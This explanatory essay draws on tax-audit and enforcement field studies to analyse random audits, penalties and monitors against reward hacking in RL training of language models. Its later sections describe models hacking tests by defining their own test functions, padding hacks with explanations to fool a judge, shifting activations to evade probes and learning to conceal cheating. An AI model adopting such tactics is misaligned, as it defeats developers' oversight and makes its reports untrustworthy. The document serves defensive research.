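The Large Taxpayers' Unit of Spain's tax agency monitors companies that report more than €6 million in revenue, auditing them more often and requiring more information from them. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018), in *Under the Radar*, found that an unusually large number of firms report revenue just below €6 million. An earlier draft, *Firms' Responses to Tax Enforcement Strategies* (2013), used the accounts of nearly all Spanish firms from 1999 to 2007. It estimates that firms cut their reported revenue by up to 7.5%, or close to half a million euros, to stay under the threshold.

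More firms did this in industries where transactions leave a better paper trail. This makes sense, because extra auditors are a bigger threat to a firm whose sales they can trace.

The Spanish firms were avoiding paperwork as well as audits, and the study doesn't show that random audits would have raised more tax. But a sharp threshold gives firms near it a reason to misreport. If the audit rate jumps from 2% to 20% at €6 million in revenue, a firm with revenue of €6.1 million can cut its audit risk by 18 percentage points by hiding a little over €100,000. If the rate instead rose evenly from 2% at €3 million to 20% at €9 million, hiding the same amount would cut the risk by only about 0.3 points.

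A developer could create the same problem by sending every response that scores above 0.9 to a stricter judge. A bad response that scores 0.95 would fail the second check, while one that scores 0.89 would keep its reward. Training would favour bad responses that score just under the threshold, even if the policy had no information about the threshold.

### When nobody knows the rate

In the standard model of tax evasion, hiding the audit rate makes no difference by itself. A taxpayer who thinks that rates of 2% and 20% are equally likely behaves as if the rate were 11%, because expected utility depends only on the average probability. Snow and Warren, in *Ambiguity About Audit Probability, Tax Compliance, and Taxpayer Welfare*, work out what happens when people don't treat probabilities this way. In their model,

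perceived chance of an audit = average of w(rate) over the rates the taxpayer considers possible

The function w gives each possible rate a weight, and it leaves the true rate unchanged when the taxpayer knows it. If w is a straight line, the perceived chance in the example is still 11%. If w gets steeper as the rate rises, the perceived chance is higher than 11%, and the taxpayer is *ambiguity-averse*. With w(rate) = rate² / 11%, it is about 18%. If w flattens as the rate rises, the perceived chance is lower than 11%, and the taxpayer is *ambiguity-loving*. With w(rate) = √(rate × 11%), it is just under 10%. Secrecy therefore leads ambiguity-averse taxpayers to declare more income and ambiguity-loving taxpayers to declare less.

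It isn't clear which effect is larger in practice. In one experiment that Snow and Warren cite, 75% of people facing a one-in-a-thousand chance of a loss were ambiguity-averse, 20% were neutral and 5% were ambiguity-loving. In a similar experiment, nearly two thirds were averse. But studies that fit one weighting curve to a typical person imply that people prefer ambiguity when the chance of a loss is below about 30%, and most real audit rates are below that. Snow and Warren conclude that secrecy may not be an effective way to increase compliance, especially since a tax office can't sort taxpayers by their attitude to ambiguity.

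Laboratory tax games are also inconclusive. Snow and Warren describe a 1982 experiment by Spicer and Thomas in which evasion responded less to the audit rate when players had vaguer information about it. If that holds generally, secrecy would reduce evasion when the true rate is low and increase it when the true rate is high. In *Institutional Uncertainty and Taxpayer Compliance* (Alm, Jackson and McKee, 1992), uncertainty about the audit rate raised compliance when players believed their own evasion had no effect on government spending. Some experiments test a different kind of uncertainty. In *Experimental Evidence on Taxpayer Reporting under Uncertainty* (Beck, Davis and Jung), participants were unsure how much of their income was taxable.

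Secrecy can also deter people because they overestimate their chance of being checked. Several studies that Snow and Warren review found that taxpayers overestimate low audit rates, as the Uruguayan firm owners did. An office that audits 1% of returns therefore has a good reason not to disclose that rate. This advantage would disappear if people learned the true rate, and there is no particular reason to expect an AI agent to guess too high.

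### The Bulgarian letters

Bulgarian employers often pay part of their workers' wages in cash and report only the rest, which avoids payroll taxes of around 30%. *How to Improve Small Firms' Payroll Tax Compliance?* (Doerrenberg, Pfrang and Schmitz, 2024) reports a 2017 experiment with the national tax agency that tested letters meant to discourage this practice. Some letters stated the firm's chance of an audit in the coming months, and the agency then carried out audits at the stated rates. Another letter said only that there was "a chance" of an audit. The table compares each group with 5,540 firms that received a neutral letter about filing taxes. The amounts are in leva (one lev was worth about 50 US cents), and the percentages come from a separate statistical model.

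| Chance of an audit in the letter | Firms | Increase in monthly wages reported, over four months | Percentage increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,908 | 298 | 2.4% |
| 10% | 2,810 | 112 | 2.0% |
| 40% | 1,124 | 437 | 5.4% |
| 60% | 650 | 665 | 5.1% |
| "A chance" | 2,757 | 216 | 3.3% |

Firms whose letter stated a 60% rate increased their reported wages by 443 leva more than firms that got the vague letter. Doerrenberg and colleagues see this as evidence against probability neglect, because frightened firms that ignored the odds would have responded equally to both letters. The evidence is weak, though, since the difference is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and in percentage terms it is 1.8 points with a standard error of 1.9. The differences in response to the four stated rates aren't statistically significant either, so the trial doesn't clearly contradict the Uruguayan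 result.

It also can't isolate the effect of ambiguity. That would require comparing the vague letter with one that states the rate its readers expected on average, and nobody asked them. In a separate survey, similar firms put their chance of a tax inspection at 47% on average, when the true figure was about 6%, but around 40% of them had left the survey's slider near the middle, which may only mean that they didn't know. If readers of the vague letter assumed 47%, the 60% letter did better simply because it stated a higher number. If they assumed 6%, the vague letter did surprisingly well, since its estimated effect was at least as large as the 10% letter's.

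A vague letter lets the agency decide later how many audits to carry out. But Doerrenberg and colleagues estimate that over ten months the 60% letter brought in 1,519 leva per firm after audit costs, compared with 387 for the vague one. The estimate for the 60% letter is very uncertain because only 650 firms were in that group.

### Checkpoints that move

Field trials of changing schedules have produced clearer results than field trials of hidden rates. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Duflo, Banerjee and Keniston, 2019) describes a trial run with the police in Rajasthan, India, as part of a campaign against drunk driving. The trial covered 40 police stations in 2010 and 183 in 2011. Each local police chief ranked the three best places to catch drunk drivers. Some stations then held every checkpoint at the best place, on the same day each week where possible. For the other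 stations, the researchers chose each night's site at random from the three. Stations on both schedules were assigned one, two or three checkpoints a week, so the planned amount of checking didn't depend on the schedule.

Drivers weren't used to being checked. Surveyors spent 925 nights at stations outside the campaign and saw only seven checkpoints.

During the campaign and the three months after it, night-time accidents fell by 17% and deaths by 25% across all stations with checkpoints, whether fixed or rotating. At stations with rotating checkpoints, accidents fell by 29% and deaths by 30%. (The paper's abstract gives the 17% and 25% as the effects of rotating checkpoints alone, but in the detailed results they are for both kinds together.) Fixed checkpoints had no statistically significant effect, and their estimated effects were two to eight times smaller than those of rotating checkpoints.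 The difference between the two schedules was statistically significant for accidents but not for deaths.

The reason seems to be that drivers switched to other roads to avoid the fixed checkpoints. Fixed checkpoints were in the best location, so they should have caught more drunk drivers than rotating ones. They did in the first two weeks, but only where police held one checkpoint a week. After six weeks, stations that held fixed checkpoints more frequently were catching fewer drunk drivers per night, while rotating checkpoints showed no such decline. Duflo and colleagues also compared stations that had one fixed checkpoint a week with stations that had three rotating ones. Police were on the main road about once a week in both groups, but the number of drunk drivers they caught there fell with each past checkpoint only where the location was fixed.

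Some of the evidence doesn't fit this explanation. At the end of the campaign, police at 109 stations held one more checkpoint, at the second-best location. Stations with fixed checkpoints had never checked that road, so if drunk drivers had been using it to avoid the main one, police should have caught many there. Instead, these stations caught significantly fewer drunk drivers there than stations outside the campaign did. Duflo and colleagues suggest that drivers who met a checkpoint on the main road concluded that the other roads were risky too. Daytime accidents also rose at stations with rotating checkpoints during the campaign, perhaps because some people started drinking earlier.

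Moving the checkpoints made them harder to predict, but it also put police on three roads instead of one. The trial can't separate these effects because it had no group in which police visited all three roads on a public timetable. Such a timetable would probably have failed, because drivers could have avoided each road on the day police were due there. When there are too few police to cover every road, any predictable schedule leaves drivers a safe road, so wider coverage works only if drivers can't tell where the police will be.

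Rotation isn't always best. Before drivers notice a campaign, the police catch the most people by staying on the busiest road. Duflo and colleagues fitted a model of how drivers learn and used it to simulate other campaigns. For drivers with no experience of checkpoints, the best campaign was longer than the one the police ran and put 35% of the checkpoints on the main road, which is close to an even split. For drivers who already knew from past campaigns how the police behaved, the best campaign lasted only 21 days and put 75% of the checkpoints on the main road, to show quickly that a campaign had begun. The second result comes entirely from the model, because the trial included no such drivers.

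### Inspecting fish stalls

Chile bans the sale of hake, a popular fish, every September while it reproduces. The vendors who sell it move in groups between street markets, with a set place for each day of the week. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) reports an experiment, run with the national fisheries agency, in which inspectors visited 83 of these groups and another 23 received no planned inspections. Inspectors visited 39 groups on a regular weekly schedule. For the other 44, the researchers picked the days at random but kept the number of visits per week the same. A vendor caught selling hake lost the fish and was fined $200, about two weeks' earnings.

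Trained shoppers then tried to buy hake at the stalls without revealing who they were. Compared with the groups that had no planned inspections, unpredictable inspections reduced the share of stalls selling hake by 19.2 percentage points. Predictable inspections reduced it by 6.0 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If predictability made no difference, a gap this large between the two effects would appear by chance about 4% of the time.

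As in Rajasthan, the regular schedule left gaps. A vendor whose Tuesday market always had inspectors could sell hake at the Friday one. Vendors did sell more on the days and in the markets that inspectors hadn't visited. The evidence for this is weaker, because the agency chose which markets to visit partly for its own convenience.

More inspections didn't help. Visiting twice a week reduced sales by 7.0 points and visiting once a week by 16.2, though this difference could easily be due to chance. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak think that frequent visits taught vendors how to avoid fines. In their model, a vendor compares two ways of selling:

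profit from selling openly = gain − fine × perceived chance of an inspection

profit from selling with a trick = gain − fine × perceived chance of an inspection × chance that the trick fails − cost of the trick

Suppose a vendor gains 1 from selling, is fined 10 if caught, and expects an inspection 20% of the time. Selling openly then loses 1 on average, so the vendor stops. But if a trick for evading inspectors costs 0.1 and fails in only 40% of inspections, selling with it earns 0.1 on average. Each inspection makes the vendor expect more inspections, which discourages selling, but it also shows the vendor where inspectors look.

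The shoppers saw two tricks. Some vendors hid the hake in a cooler and sold it to people who asked. Others put it on ice and claimed to have frozen it in August, before the ban. Inspectors were much less likely to fine these vendors, many of whom told the shoppers that the fish was actually fresh. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected areas used one of the tricks, while none did in uninspected markets more than 10 kilometres from any inspected one.

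A random schedule couldn't close these loopholes, because inspectors were lenient about "frozen" fish whenever they came. Likewise, randomizing the judges that score a policy can't stop it from exploiting a flaw that all of them miss.

Unpredictability also cost more, since inspectors had to be on call for longer periods. A separate part of the trial tested an easier measure to run, a campaign of letters, flyers and posters asking shoppers not to buy hake in September. The campaign reduced sales by about 13 points without any inspections. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak found it almost as cost-effective as enforcement, and the government later expanded it.

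Unpredictability can lose its advantage when there are very few inspectors, for the same reason that crackdowns can work. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak prove this for vendors who sell in two markets and have had time to learn the inspection rates. An agency with too few inspectors to deter sales in both markets does better to send them all to one, while an agency with enough can stop sales in both by spreading visits evenly.

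### Random or risk-scored audits

Most inspectors don't choose cases purely at random, because they have some idea of where the violations are. Tax authorities tend to concentrate audits on large firms (DiGregorio and Paradisi, 2022), and many score returns by how suspicious they look.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 taxpayers hide income and the tax office can do 50 audits. If it chooses people at random, it catches five evaders on average. If it uses a risk score to pick out a group in which 40% hide income, it catches 20. But evaders who learn that the score depends on large deductions can claim smaller ones and leave out some income instead. The audits will then fall mostly on honest people who really do have large deductions.

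The number of evaders caught is also a poor measure of deterrence, because audits that deter everyone catch nobody. Snow and Warren cite a 2004 laboratory experiment by Clark and colleagues that measured compliance directly. It compared purely random audits with two rules that made a player's chance of an audit depend on conditions, and random audits produced the highest compliance. But this is one experiment, and its simple rules were much easier to work out than a tax office's scoring formula.

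The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses both targeted and random audits. According to Snow and Warren, it selects most returns with a closely guarded formula that looks for unusual levels of income, deductions and credits. In the early 2000s, after a gap of about ten years, it also resumed a programme of random audits, which it uses to measure compliance and update the formula. The IRS needs random audits because audits of suspicious returns can't show how much evasion the formula misses, including new forms of evasion that don't raise a return's score.

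A few random audits are enough for this purpose but not for deterrence. If the office in the example makes 40 audits by score and 10 at random, a taxpayer who knows how to get a low score faces about a 1% chance of an audit. At normal penalties, that is far too low to make evasion unprofitable. The office would have to audit a much larger share of taxpayers at random, or use the random audits to find what the score misses and correct the score.

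A developer faces the same choice when a monitoring model rates an AI agent's work for signs of cheating and human reviewers can read only a small part of it. Reviewers find the most cheating per hour by reading the work rated most suspicious, as long as the ratings are good. But they never see cheating that an agent has learned to make look ordinary unless they also read a random sample of the work the monitor passes. If they find cheating in four of 200 randomly chosen pieces, the developer can estimate that about 2% of the work the monitor passes contains cheating that a human can recognize.

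## Random audits and penalties during training

Reviewers who read a random sample of an agent's work can estimate how much cheating a monitor misses. Developers can also use random samples in training. A judge that uses few resources scores every response. A check that uses more resources then examines a random share of the high-scoring ones, and any response it identifies as a hack loses reward.

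*Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that a developer needs some extra information of this kind. If a developer keeps the full record of a training run, including every response, score and update, but knows nothing about correctness beyond what the judge reports, the record would look the same whether every accepted response was correct or many were hacks. A program that reads only the record would flag hacking equally often in both cases.

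### The break-even audit rate

Let h be the reward for an undetected hack, p the audit probability, s the chance that an audit recognizes the hack, and F the fine that the developer then subtracts. The hack's average reward is

h − p × s × F

If honest responses average g, hacking stops paying on average when

p > (h − g) / (s × F)

Suppose a hack earns 1, an honest response earns 0.6, and an audit always detects a hack. If a caught hack simply loses its reward, F is 1 and the developer has to audit more than 40% of responses. With a fine of 10, just over 4% is enough. The required rate also depends on the prompt. If the policy can't solve a problem and its honest attempts earn 0, the developer has to audit more than 10% of responses even with a fine of 10.

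Because GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, a developer using it can't save money in the way this formula suggests, by auditing very rarely and setting enormous penalties.

### Why a larger fine doesn't replace audits

Suppose a group contains eight hacks that earn a reward of 1 and eight honest responses that earn 0.6. The developer audits each response with 4% probability and penalizes each hack it catches by 10. In about 72% of such groups, the audits miss all eight hacks. The mean reward is then 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so each hack gets an advantage of +1 and each honest response gets −1.

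If the audits catch one hack, its reward falls to −9, which lowers the mean to about 0.18 and raises the standard deviation to about 2.4. The caught hack's advantage is −3.86, each of the other seven hacks gets +0.35, and each honest response gets only +0.18.

A larger fine would hardly change this, because it raises the standard deviation almost in proportion. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, prove that the caught response's advantage approaches a fixed limit as the fine grows. In a group of 16, that limit is −√15, or about −3.87, with the standard deviation used here. (It is −3.75 with the slightly larger version that some training programs use.)

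Averaged over every possible number of catches, the eight hacks' advantages sum to +5.3, compared with +8 without audits. Training therefore still reinforces hacking, even though hacks and honest responses earn the same reward on average. An infinite fine would only reduce the sum to +5.2. To bring it to zero, the developer has to audit much more often than the break-even formula suggests:

| Fine | Audit rate needed on raw reward | Audit rate needed after GRPO's division |
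|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 41% |
| 10 | 4% | 17% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 16% |

Rare hacks require even more audits. If one response hacks and the other 15 earn 0.6, the hack's advantage is +3.87 when the audit misses it and −3.87 when the audit catches it, however large the fine is. The developer has to audit half of such hacks to bring their average advantage to zero. In real groups the honest scores vary, which makes the contrast less stark.

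If all 16 responses are hacks, an audit lowers the probability of the caught hack but raises the probability of the others, because the advantages always sum to zero. The audit therefore creates no net push away from hacking.

The sum of the hacks' advantages seems useful for predicting whether hacking will die down during training. Li and colleagues measured a similar total at the start of 39 training runs, and its sign correctly predicted the outcome in 33 of them.

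The same distortion appears in a task without audits. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to predict the probability of yes-or-no events. Suppose an event happens 70% of the time. Under their scoring rule, a prediction of 99% scores slightly better than 70% when the event happens and far worse when it doesn't, so 70% scores better on average. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the frequent small wins count about as much as the rare heavy losses. In a simulated task, GRPO pushed predictions to the most extreme values available. When Qwen3-4B predicted the results of real gene experiments, its stated probabilities were off by about 29 percentage points on average with the division and 4 without it.

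### Ways to restore the effect of an audit

One remedy is to skip the division, as Dr. GRPO does. In the example, the hacks' advantages then sum to zero on average at an audit rate of exactly 4%, and to less than zero at higher rates. Li and colleagues prove that without the division, the average update depends only on each hack's audit probability multiplied by the change in its reward.

Deterrence then comes from rare but very large updates. In the example, the caught hack has an advantage of about −9.2, while a hack in a group without a catch has +0.2. Many training programs cap the size of an update or rescale it by the size of recent ones, and Li and colleagues note that either practice breaks the guarantee. Skipping the division also changes which prompts matter most. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* shows that the division normally gives extra weight to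 the easiest and hardest prompts.

A developer can instead audit whole groups. If an audit catches all eight hacks in a group, each gets −1 instead of +1, and each honest response gets +1. But a developer who chooses groups at random must audit half of them, compared with 17% for single audits with a penalty of 10. Whole-group audits therefore help only if the developer chooses the groups well or increases the correction to make up for the groups that weren't audited.

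A separate penalty term avoids the problem by subtracting the fine after the division. The break-even rate in the example is then 1 divided by the fine, so a fine of 25 requires auditing 4% of the hacks. The penalty also pushes the policy somewhat away from hacking when all 16 responses hack. But that push is weak if the policy almost always hacks on that prompt, because most of the probability that the caught hack loses then goes to other hacks.

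*Verifier Errors in RLVR* takes a related approach, using audited responses to compute a correction that it adds to the ordinary update. In its experiments, this correction reduced hacks and increased correctness even when audits covered only some responses.

### Choosing which groups to audit

Li and colleagues first audit the groups in which the fewest responses passed the initial check. In a group of 16 where every passing response is a hack, a single passing hack has an advantage of 3.75, while eight passing hacks have 0.97 each. One audit therefore changes the update more when it corrects a lone hack than when it corrects one of eight.

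They also set the reward for a caught hack as far below the failing score as the passing score is above it, so auditing every passing response in such a group exactly reverses the advantages. If caught hacks received the ordinary failing score instead, the advantages would fall to zero.

The experiment trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems from LeetCode. A response could hack the low-compute check by defining its own test function, which the check would then run instead of the real tests. The reward was 3.5 for passing, 0.5 for failing with code that compiled, and −2.5 for a caught hack. Training ran for 40 steps, starting from a checkpoint at which 24% of responses were hacks. Audits could cover at most a third of the passing responses.

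| Which passing responses the developer audits | Share of hacks late in training, three runs |
|---|---|
| All those in the groups with the fewest passes | Near zero |
| All those in randomly chosen groups | 36% to 52% |
| Randomly chosen single responses | 46% to 56% |

Auditing the groups with the fewest passes also took about half as many audits as auditing single responses at random, because the audit budget shrinks as hacks disappear.

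Random single audits may have failed partly because they caught too few hacks to make hacking less rewarding than honest attempts on hard problems. With a third of hacks caught, a hack still earned an average reward of about 1.5. An honest attempt averages that much only if it solves the problem about a third of the time.

The size of the penalty also mattered. When caught hacks got the ordinary failing score, auditing the groups with the fewest passes worked no better than auditing random groups, and hacking spread to groups with more passes. The rule is predictable in that it rarely audits prompts on which many responses pass.

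In a second environment, Countdown-Code, Li and colleagues tried random audits with corrections scaled up to match a full audit on average. These also reduced hacking, but the final policies were 6 to 12 percentage points less accurate on new problems than those trained with the fewest-passes rule. Policies trained with a full audit were within about two points of that rule's accuracy, so most of the loss came from the randomness of the audits rather than the correction itself.

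### Training the auditor too

In these experiments, the auditor stays the same throughout. Agarwal and colleagues train it alongside the policy, which they call the solver. The solver gains something by misbehaving and loses reward when the auditor catches it. The auditor earns a reward for each catch but pays for every audit and every false alarm. Their equilibrium is

share of honest answers = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm)

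audit rate = solver's gain from misbehaving / solver's loss when caught

Suppose the solver gains 0.2 by misbehaving and loses 2 when caught, while the auditor gains 1 for each catch and loses 0.1 per audit and 0.5 per false alarm. The solver is then honest 60% of the time, and the auditor checks 10% of answers. As in the inspection game, a harsher penalty for the solver lowers the audit rate but doesn't make the solver honest more often.

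Two models that learn gradually won't generally settle at this point. Training can instead make them cycle, as in inspection games. Frequent audits make the solver honest, so auditing is no longer worthwhile. Audits then become rarer, and the solver misbehaves again.

Agarwal and colleagues respond by changing the rewards during training. A controller picks one of eight reward tables, trains the solver and then the auditor with it, and scores the results on held-out problems. A correct answer that the auditor leaves alone counts as 1, a wrong answer that it catches as 0.5, and a wrong answer that it misses as −1. The controller then picks the next table partly at random, favoring those that recently worked well.

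The experiment used two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, one as the solver and one as the auditor. The solver either wrote a program or declined to answer, and the auditor could write one test meant to expose a bug. Before training, 61.9% of the solver's responses were wrong programs. Training with the changing rewards reduced this to 28.6%. The rate was 60.8% with fixed rewards of 0 or 1, 59.8% with the controller's default table throughout, and 62.2% when the solver trained alone.

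In the run with the default table, the auditor nearly stopped auditing as correct programs became common. Partway through training, it skipped writing a test 99.7% of the time.

Much of the improvement came from the solver declining to answer. When the researchers forced it to answer the problems it had declined, it failed on 86% of them, compared with 58% of all problems, so it chose fairly well when to decline. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, wrong programs fell to 56.8%, from 84.0% with the fixed rewards of 0 or 1. But the solver declined so often there that it solved fewer problems overall.

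Each method had only one run. The experiment also doesn't test protection against a weak judge, because real test suites determined whether the solver's programs earned the reward for a correct answer. It's unclear how much the controller's choices contributed. The controller used each of the eight tables 8 to 11 times, and its final estimates of their value were almost identical. All the comparison runs kept their rewards fixed, so the results don't show whether the controller did better than random switching between tables.

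Agarwal and colleagues also propose, but don't test, a scheme in which a trusted judge reviews every answer the auditor flags and a random share of those it doesn't. If the judge finds an error the auditor didn't flag, both models can lose reward, so the auditor can't do well by never flagging anything.

### Penalties and filtering with imperfect monitors

Even a resource-intensive check makes mistakes, and those mistakes matter more when the policy can learn them. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B in a coding environment with the same loophole that Li and colleagues used. They monitored it with either a language-model judge or a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations. The monitor checked every response, so these experiments test penalties without random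 sampling. They ran each method ten times.

Simply penalizing flagged responses failed in most runs. The policy learned to surround its hacks with explanations that kept the judge from flagging them. The share of hacks with an explanation after the code rose from 5% without a monitor to 29% with the judge. With the probe, the policy first used hacks that the probe already missed, and later its internal activations changed, which lowered the probe's scores.

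Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by taking the correct verdict and sometimes flipping it at random. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors of similar or higher accuracy, since the policy could not exploit random errors. With the 90% monitor, a hack earned an average reward of 0.8 and an honest attempt about 1.25, so the penalties made hacking less rewarding than an honest attempt.

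Drawing a different judge each time might not have prevented the hacking. After the policy trained against one judge, its hacks reduced that judge's accuracy by 43% and the accuracy of three judges it had never trained against by 30% to 34%.

A developer can also exclude flagged responses from the reward comparison instead of penalizing them. Suppose a monitor removes four of the eight hacks from the group of 16. Each remaining hack's advantage rises from +1 to +1.41, but the hacks' total advantage falls from 8 to about 5.7, so filtering slows the reinforcement of hacking without reversing it.

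In the experiments, filtering stopped the policy's activations from shifting to evade the probe, but the policy still found hacks that the probe missed. Filtering did not help with the judge. Strong penalties suppressed hacking better than weak ones but created more pressure to evade the monitor. In the harshest probe setting, 40% of runs ended up writing almost only wrong answers.

Monitoring worked considerably better after Wong and colleagues made the monitors flag more responses, used easier training problems, and either switched to a stronger judge or filtered with the probe. In a medical chat task, these changes cut the share of answers that agreed with a patient's wrong diagnosis by 22 to 23 percentage points, to about the level reached when training didn't reward such agreement. In a biography-writing task, the improved judge eliminated a hack that involved inventing facts, but the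 improved probe reduced it by only 9 points.

### When penalties favour hacks that go undetected

An audit that detects every kind of hack equally well lowers their average rewards equally. But if some hacks are harder to detect, the penalty gives them an advantage over the others, and training can replace easily detected hacks with ones the audit usually misses.

Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, works this out for an agent that can work honestly, cheat openly or conceal its cheating. Finishing a task earns 1, and a detected cheat loses that reward. Concealment becomes more profitable than open cheating when

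chance of detecting open cheating − chance of detecting concealed cheating > cost of concealment

In his main example, the monitor detects 90% of open cheating and 10% of concealed cheating. Cheating lowers the agent's payoff by 0.01, and concealing it lowers the payoff by another 0.02. Open cheating earns 0.09 on average and concealed cheating earns 0.87. Honest work earns 0.95 on a task the agent can solve and nothing on one it can't, so the penalty restores honesty on solvable tasks but leads the agent to cheat and conceal it on the rest. An agent that can't tell which tasks are solvable conceals its cheating whenever it thinks honest work has more than about an 8% chance of failing.

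In the example, the share of episodes that the monitor flags falls from 29% to 3%, which would look like success to the developer. A second monitor, which isn't used in training and detects 60% of concealed cheating, still flags 18% of episodes.

Penalizing only a random share of the detected cases doesn't remove this problem. If the developer penalizes 10% of them, the average reward is 0.90 for open cheating, 0.95 for honest work and 0.96 for concealed cheating, so concealed cheating has the highest reward even on tasks the agent could solve. Larger fines widen the gap between open and concealed cheating. In the main example, where the developer penalizes every detected case, a fine of more than 8.7 times the reward would make concealed cheating unprofitable on unsolvable tasks. But this works only if the monitor flags concealed cheating more often than honest work, and GRPO's division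 limits the effect of any fine.

No one has tested the model directly on language models, and some evidence goes against it. Hochberg reanalysed coding models from an earlier project, *The Obfuscation Atlas*, in which developers rewarded solutions for passing visible tests and penalized those that a deception probe flagged. He counted the models whose pass rate on the visible tests was more than 30 percentage points above their pass rate on all the tests. Without a penalty, 21 of 29 models had such a gap, compared with 13 of 90 with the strongest penalty. Penalties that catch enough cheating can therefore reduce it overall, even when they also favour concealment.

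OpenAI doesn't take away rewards from training examples that its misalignment monitors flag, because it doesn't want training to teach models to evade the monitors. Hochberg recommends fixing the flaw that made cheating profitable, so that hidden cheating earns nothing either. Where that isn't possible, he suggests also rewarding agents for correctly reporting that they can't solve a task, and checking a sample of those reports. In his simulations of a small neural network, 98 of 100 runs ended in honest reports when this reward was in place before the penalty, but half of 100 runs still ended in concealed cheating when the two began together.

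## What a policy or agent can learn about the draw

When judges and audits are random, a policy can still learn the *distribution*, meaning which judges are in the pool and how often each one scores, from thousands of rewards. But it can't predict the draw, meaning which judge will score the current response, because the draws are independent.

Drawing a judge at random can deter a hack when the draw is hidden but not when the agent can see it. Suppose a developer draws judge A 50% of the time, judge B 30% and judge C 20%, and a hack scores 1 with A and C but 0 with B. The hack averages 0.7, so an agent that can't see the draw does better with honest work, which scores 0.8 with every judge. An agent that can see the draw could use the hack for A and C and work honestly for B, averaging 0.94.

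Audits also underestimate misconduct when the audited party can see the draw. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates company reporting. In the simulation, audits found no misreporting when the schedule was public and the full gap of 0.05 when it was private.

### Averaging out a random defence

Research on image classifiers showed in 2018 that a random defence gains little if an attacker can learn its distribution. An attacker usually follows the *gradient*, the direction of change in the pixels that increases the classifier's error fastest. One defence resized and padded every image at random before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one size and position could be useless for the next one.

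Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, got around this with a technique called *expectation over transformation*. The attacker simulates the random step many times and averages the results:

attack direction = average, over k simulated draws, of the gradient for each draw

The noise in this average over k draws shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, so 100 draws leave a tenth of the noise of a single draw. The attacker only needs to find one change to the image that works for most draws, so it doesn't have to guess the next one. This method reduced accuracy on attacked images to zero against the resizing defence.

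GRPO does similar averaging as a side effect, because each update combines many prompts with different draws, and a run makes thousands of updates. The policy receives only scores, not the judge's gradients, so it needs more draws than it would with gradients, but training supplies them.

A policy trained on the average reward across a pool of judges learns the attack that works best against the whole pool, but that attack may still work poorly. If the judges have different blind spots, the pool can therefore still protect against reward hacking after the policy has fully adapted to it.

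### The reusable holdout

A developer who repeatedly checks a model against hidden test cases also learns something about those cases from each result. Suppose 100 checkpoints are equally good, and each would pass half of all possible cases. On a hidden set of 1,000 cases, each pass rate has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best checkpoint will score about 54% by luck. A developer who keeps that checkpoint, adjusts the training and tests again will gradually fit the model to the hidden set.

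Statisticians call such a set a *holdout*. In *The reusable holdout* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues present an algorithm, Thresholdout, that answers many questions about a holdout while revealing little about its individual cases. The developer chooses a threshold T and a budget B. Each question asks for an average, such as a model's accuracy, and the algorithm handles it as follows:

1. Compute the average on the training cases and on the holdout.
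2. Compare the difference between the two averages with T, after adding random noise to the comparison.
3. If the difference is below the noisy threshold, report the training average.
4. If it is above, report the holdout average with some random noise, and subtract 1 from B.
5. When B reaches zero, stop answering.

With a threshold of 4 points, if a model passes 72% of the training cases and 70% of the holdout, the developer will usually get the answer 72% and learn only that the two figures roughly agree. If the model instead passes 60% of the holdout, the answer will be close to 60% and will use up one unit of the budget.

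The budget therefore limits how many times the algorithm can reveal overfitting, and other questions don't count towards it. Dwork and colleagues prove that, for a holdout of n cases, the total number of questions can grow exponentially with n, and the number of answers that reveal overfitting roughly with n². Their proof uses *differential privacy*, a guarantee that changing any one case would barely change the probability of any answer.

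They also tested Thresholdout on data with 10,000 random features and random labels, where no classifier can truly do better than 50%. When an analyst used an ordinary holdout to choose features, the resulting classifier appeared to be more than 60% accurate. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed near 50%.

This protects a developer from mistaking the peculiarities of 1,000 cases for real quality, but it doesn't protect against a judge's blind spot. If the judge accepts gibberish on every prompt, the holdout results will correctly predict that it accepts gibberish on new prompts too, and the noise won't reduce the advantage of producing it. Thresholdout also returns averages over many cases, while GRPO needs a score for each response, so Thresholdout is better suited to a developer's periodic checks than to the training reward.

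### Renewing the pool

Changing the judges or rubrics before the policy has learned to exploit them can also limit adaptation. In the work by Lyu and colleagues, the policy's use of junk strings rose sharply only after the strings had been rewarded hundreds of times, which takes roughly 80 to 270 steps at three rewards per step. Replacing the judge every 50 steps might interrupt this learning if the new judge rejects the string.

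If every replacement judge comes from the same source, though, replacing judges only makes the pool larger, and its judges still share the same blind spots. To change the average, the developer has to find out what the policy is exploiting and correct it.

In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei and colleagues (2025) add criteria to the rubric during training. A language model compares responses from the current policy with responses from a reference policy and turns important differences into criteria. If the policy has started to pad its answers, for example, the comparison can expose the padding and a new criterion can penalize it. The method improved results by up to 8% over fixed rubrics on benchmarks that included AlpacaEval and GPQA. Those benchmarks measure the quality of the final answers, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from less reward hacking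 and how much from more useful criteria.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, train a rubric writer and a judge in turns, keeping one fixed while training the other. The training data consists of pairs of responses, with the better response in each pair labeled. The writer produces a rubric, the judge uses it to pick a response, and the model being trained earns a reward when the pick matches the label. The judge is trained first because the writer's updates are noisier early on, when different rubrics for the same pair can lead the judge to different verdicts.

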